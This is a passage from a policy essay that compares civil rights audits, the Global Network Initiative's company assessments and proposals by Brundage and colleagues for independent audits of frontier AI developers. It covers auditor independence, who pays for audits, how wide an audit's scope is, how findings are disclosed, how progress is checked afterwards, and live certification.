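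On access, the auditor can interview any employee who knows something relevant, and the company helps set up a confidential way for staff to talk. The auditor also has to look for evidence outside the company and report any important information that was missing and why. But the auditor can report missing information only if they know it exists.

The company agrees to let an outside auditor return and check whether it carried out the recommendations. Its board oversees the whole process.

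The standards don't require auditors to measure discrimination against employees in detail. PolicyLink says an audit's purpose is not to analyse pay equity or "disparate impact" (whether a policy harms one group more than others), though the auditor can look at general patterns in employment data. This limit may make companies more willing to agree to an audit, because they worry that such findings could be used against them in court. But it also means a company could meet all nine standards without learning how large its racial gaps are.

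The standards are voluntary. By the time they came out, Amazon's audit was almost finished and those of Airbnb, Facebook and Google were long over, so none of these audits can show whether the standards work.

### The Global Network Initiative as a test

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has more of a record. It dates from 2008 and has 125 members, including companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Its member companies promise to protect users' free expression and privacy, particularly when governments demand data or the removal of posts. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* describes how it checks on them every two to three years:

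1. GNI's board, which represents all four kinds of member, accredits the organisations that can carry out assessments.
2. An accredited assessor reviews the company's policies and a set of real cases.
3. The company can correct factual errors and suggest some revisions and redactions.
4. A GNI committee makes an initial decision, and the board makes the final one.
5. GNI publishes a report covering the companies it assessed, and each company has six months to tell the public its own result.

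The board can order corrective steps, put a company under special review or expel it. This gives the board more power than Murphy had at Facebook, although expulsion is a weak threat to a company that no longer values its membership.

GNI has kept this up for years. Its fourth round covered 11 companies, with 114 interviews and 88 cases (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023). That is an average of eight cases per company, a tiny sample of the thousands of government requests that a large company receives each year. Google completed its fifth assessment in 2025 and Meta its fourth (Anjum, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, 2026). None of the civil rights audits of these companies is known to have had a second round.

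The published results are less impressive. Anjum reports that assessors advised Zoom to set up a human rights team under a senior leader, and advised the telecoms company MTN to simplify its guidance for regional staff. The same part of the article describes how Google and Meta organise their human rights work but mentions no recommendations to either company.

Anjum also describes Meta as having a comprehensive framework that monitors human rights risks and triggers further assessments when those risks pass set thresholds. In the same year, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for changing its hateful speech rules hastily. Both accounts may be accurate. GNI concentrates on government demands, so its assessor may have had no reason to examine the new rules. But a favourable assessment of a company's systems doesn't show that its leaders used them for a particular decision.

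The Global Network Initiative combines the cases in its public reports and makes many of them anonymous. Its *Assessment Reports* explains that this protects companies' ability to resist excessive government demands. That is a good reason, and AI assessors will have similar ones. But the practice usually prevents outsiders from connecting a failure to the company responsible, or telling whether that company did better the next time.

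The board's independence is also open to question. Companies help to govern the body that judges them, and a company's representative might go easy on another company in expectation of the same treatment later. The non-company members are supposed to prevent this, but they may be finding it harder after what GNI's chair, Vicky Bowman, described as "drastic budget cuts" affecting civil society and academia in 2025 (Anjum (2026), in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*).

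The Global Network Initiative's (GNI) test is fairly lenient. Under *The Assessment Toolkit* (2025), GNI's board decides whether a company is making a good-faith effort "with improvement over time", so a company could pass by improving from a low starting point. GNI's example shows that a standing body can keep companies coming back for assessment, but readers can't tell from its public reports how much users have benefited.

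### When the company chooses its auditor

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and developers to use standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor with the weakest terms. Under their proposal, the fee couldn't depend on the result, and a lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the audited company. People moving between auditors and developers would face a cooling-off period. GNI already bars its assessors from working for a company, or advising it on GNI matters, for 12 months after assessing it.

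These rules would have restricted some of the jobs that Facebook's and Airbnb's auditors later took with their clients. Disclosure alone would have changed little, because Murphy and Cacace had already told readers about their consulting plans.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations that includes METR, has written AEF-1, a first standard for such contracts. It requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Miles Brundage, who co-founded the research institute AVERI, calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI* and wants a more demanding one. AVERI belongs to the forum and helped to write AEF-1.

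The main objection to strict rules is that there aren't enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in assessing frontier AI. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of those who know the systems best. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on assessments led by someone else.

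Auditors with so few potential clients would also find it hard to avoid depending on one of them. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. An AI auditor with four equal clients would get 25% of its fees from each. It could also audit other kinds of companies, but it would then need staff with other skills.

The more fundamental solution is for someone else to pay. The paper lists several possibilities:

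- insurers
- a fund run by a regulator
- businesses that use the AI in high-stakes work
- a levy on the industry.

An insurer has good reason to want the truth, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers are already trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage, and according to the paper, insurance will probably work better for everyday business risks than for the deeper uncertainties of developing frontier models. An auditor working for an insurer might therefore neglect the rare catastrophes that worry many safety researchers most. A regulator's fund would avoid this problem, but audits would then depend on a government's willingness to continue them.

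Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they don't recommend one. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI and helps fund AVERI, so it is to their credit that they don't firmly recommend insurers. They wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and Illinois has passed an audit law under which developers still choose and pay their auditors.

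Financial auditing offers mixed evidence on the other safeguards. The paper cites research suggesting that auditors do better work when the person in charge has to sign the findings. But it acknowledges that conflicts of interest persisted in the United States after the reforms that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. These safeguards are worth having, but auditors will probably still worry about losing clients.

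The proposed rules also leave some questions about donations unanswered. AVERI, unlike METR, accepts money from some employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage disclosed these ties, but the field has not agreed on which are acceptable.

### When the scope is too narrow

The civil rights standards allow a narrow audit if the auditor gives a credible reason in the report. PolicyLink warns that a company that sticks to "noncontroversial" subjects may only draw attention to what it left out, which describes the reaction to Amazon's audit quite well. But Amazon could have offered a respectable reason for the narrow scope, such as the size of its hourly workforce, and the standards don't specify who would decide whether that reason was credible.

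Brundage and colleagues would have audits start with the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They worry that an auditor could correctly find a developer's best-known product safe while missing a more dangerous model that only its staff use. At AAL-3, auditors could examine whatever concerned them, and at lower levels they could still change the scope as they learned more. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it, as financial auditors do.

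METR's work at OpenAI is evidence that the flexibility to widen an audit's scope produces better findings, because METR got most of its transcripts only after it had pointed out gaps in the data. But OpenAI could have refused, so the case doesn't show that developers will accept an auditor's right to widen the scope.

A broad audit also costs more and can become superficial, as Facebook's did on privacy. The paper proposes that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. That could work, though the lead might not know enough to notice a specialist's mistake. Auditors could also examine the entire company lightly and then choose two or three areas to study in depth, which would at least prevent the company from choosing them.

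### When the company withholds findings

Under the AI proposal, the full report would go to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. If the company and auditor disagreed about what to remove, they would go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one existed.

This would have helped with Meta's four-page summary of its India assessment. Foley Hoag would have had to vouch for the summary or refuse, and the public would have learned something either way. More of Meta's executives might also have read the findings.

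The civil rights standards are weaker here because they let a company withhold anything covered by legal privilege. Under the standards, the company should still publish enough for outsiders to judge whether the audit met its aims and whether there is a plan to fix the problems. But a company could put most of an audit under privilege from the start, as Meta did in India, and then argue about how much disclosure is enough.

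METR already says in some of its reports whether redactions affected anything important, so an attestation is practical. But it is unclear how much readers should trust one, because an auditor who hoped to keep a developer's cooperation, as METR did with OpenAI, might approve a summary that was accurate but too favorable.

Developers might object that arbitration would give another group access to their secrets. They could reduce that risk by having the arbitrator read the report at the developer's offices, as some assessors already do with sensitive material. Arbitration could also take months, by which time the model might be obsolete. A short deadline would help. If the company missed it, the auditor's version would be published without any details that could help someone cause serious harm.

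### When the company scores its own progress

PolicyLink suggests that the returning auditor produce a "report card" on the company's progress. If Facebook's auditors had done this, Meta couldn't have moved ongoing work into its list of successes without someone outside the company noticing.

The requirement has two loopholes. The standard says the company agrees to the check, but the accompanying explanation says only that the company "should consider" bringing the auditor back. The check also comes after the company has completed the recommendations, so a slow company could put it off for years. Poor progress is grounds for an earlier audit, but the company decides when that applies.

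Bringing back the auditor who gave the advice saves time, but it gives the auditor a reason to report that the advice worked. BSR was in this position when it reviewed its recommendations on the Oversight Board, yet it reported good progress on only half of them. Guidehouse, which hadn't designed Meta's advertising system, found faults in the process that Meta would have had little reason to publicise. Two cases aren't much evidence, but in both the outside firm's account was more informative than Meta's own totals.

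AI auditors could verify more than rights auditors could. At AAL-2 they would repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the model they examined was the one the public was using. They could also repeat an attack that had worked before to see whether the company had fixed the weakness. Rights auditors had no such way to test whether Facebook's new rules worked, because they could not rerun the 2020 election.

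To stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some tests secret and developers to promise not to train on them. Auditors would also need to vary their attacks, because a developer could otherwise earn a good score by blocking only the original versions, without making the model much safer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker that would show each developer's policies, auditor and latest audit conclusions. The tracker would be more useful if it also listed every recommendation and who had checked it.

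### When the company later reverses a change

Live certification, as Brundage and colleagues call it, is the closest thing to a safeguard against reversal. An auditor's certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If one changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Companies would tell their auditors about changes in advance.

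Other industries do something similar. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. The paper shows that the idea is workable, but gives no evidence that it prevents companies from backing out of commitments.

With live certification, Meta might have faced greater consequences for its changes in January 2025. If an auditor had certified Meta's civil rights work on the condition that it keep a vice president and a team for it, Meta would have lost the certificate or faced a new review once it broke up the team. Meta could still have gone ahead, but customers and investors would have had a clear signal from someone other than its critics.

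It is difficult to decide which changes are material. AI developers update their systems so often that a strict rule could suspend certificates every week, and people would learn to ignore the suspensions. A loose rule would let a company weaken a safeguard in many small steps. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold.

The system would also be better at checking software than at checking a company's promises. Automated monitoring can detect a changed filter within minutes, but the paper suggests examining slower-moving areas, such as governance and safety culture, only once or twice a year. A developer could disband a safety team the day after the auditor left. Telling the auditor beforehand would help, but the public might not find out until the next report.

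The civil rights standards rely on repeat audits. PolicyLink expects most companies to need one every four to five years, or sooner if a remedy fails or a serious new problem appears. On that schedule, Facebook's next audit would have been due between July 2024 and July 2025. It could have finished just before Meta ended its diversity programmes or started just after, and either way Meta would not have had to explain the decision before making it.

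GNI's test may be stricter than it looks, because a company that has withdrawn a protection will find it harder to show improvement over time. But the board judges the company's efforts as a whole, so progress elsewhere could make up for the loss.

Under a simple, direct rule, a company that planned to withdraw a commitment it had made in response to an audit would first announce the plan, give its reasons and let the auditor publish a short assessment of the likely effects. The Oversight Board asked Meta for an assessment of this kind in April 2025, three months after the new speech rules took effect, but it would have been more useful in December 2024, before they did.

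Such a rule would need exceptions. A developer may have to change a safeguard within hours to stop an attack, and announcing some changes in advance would help attackers. Companies might also make fewer promises if withdrawing them became more awkward. Some reversals are sensible, as Meta's looser ban on praising dangerous groups may have been. The rule would still allow reversals and only require the company to explain them, which a company with a good reason should be able to do.
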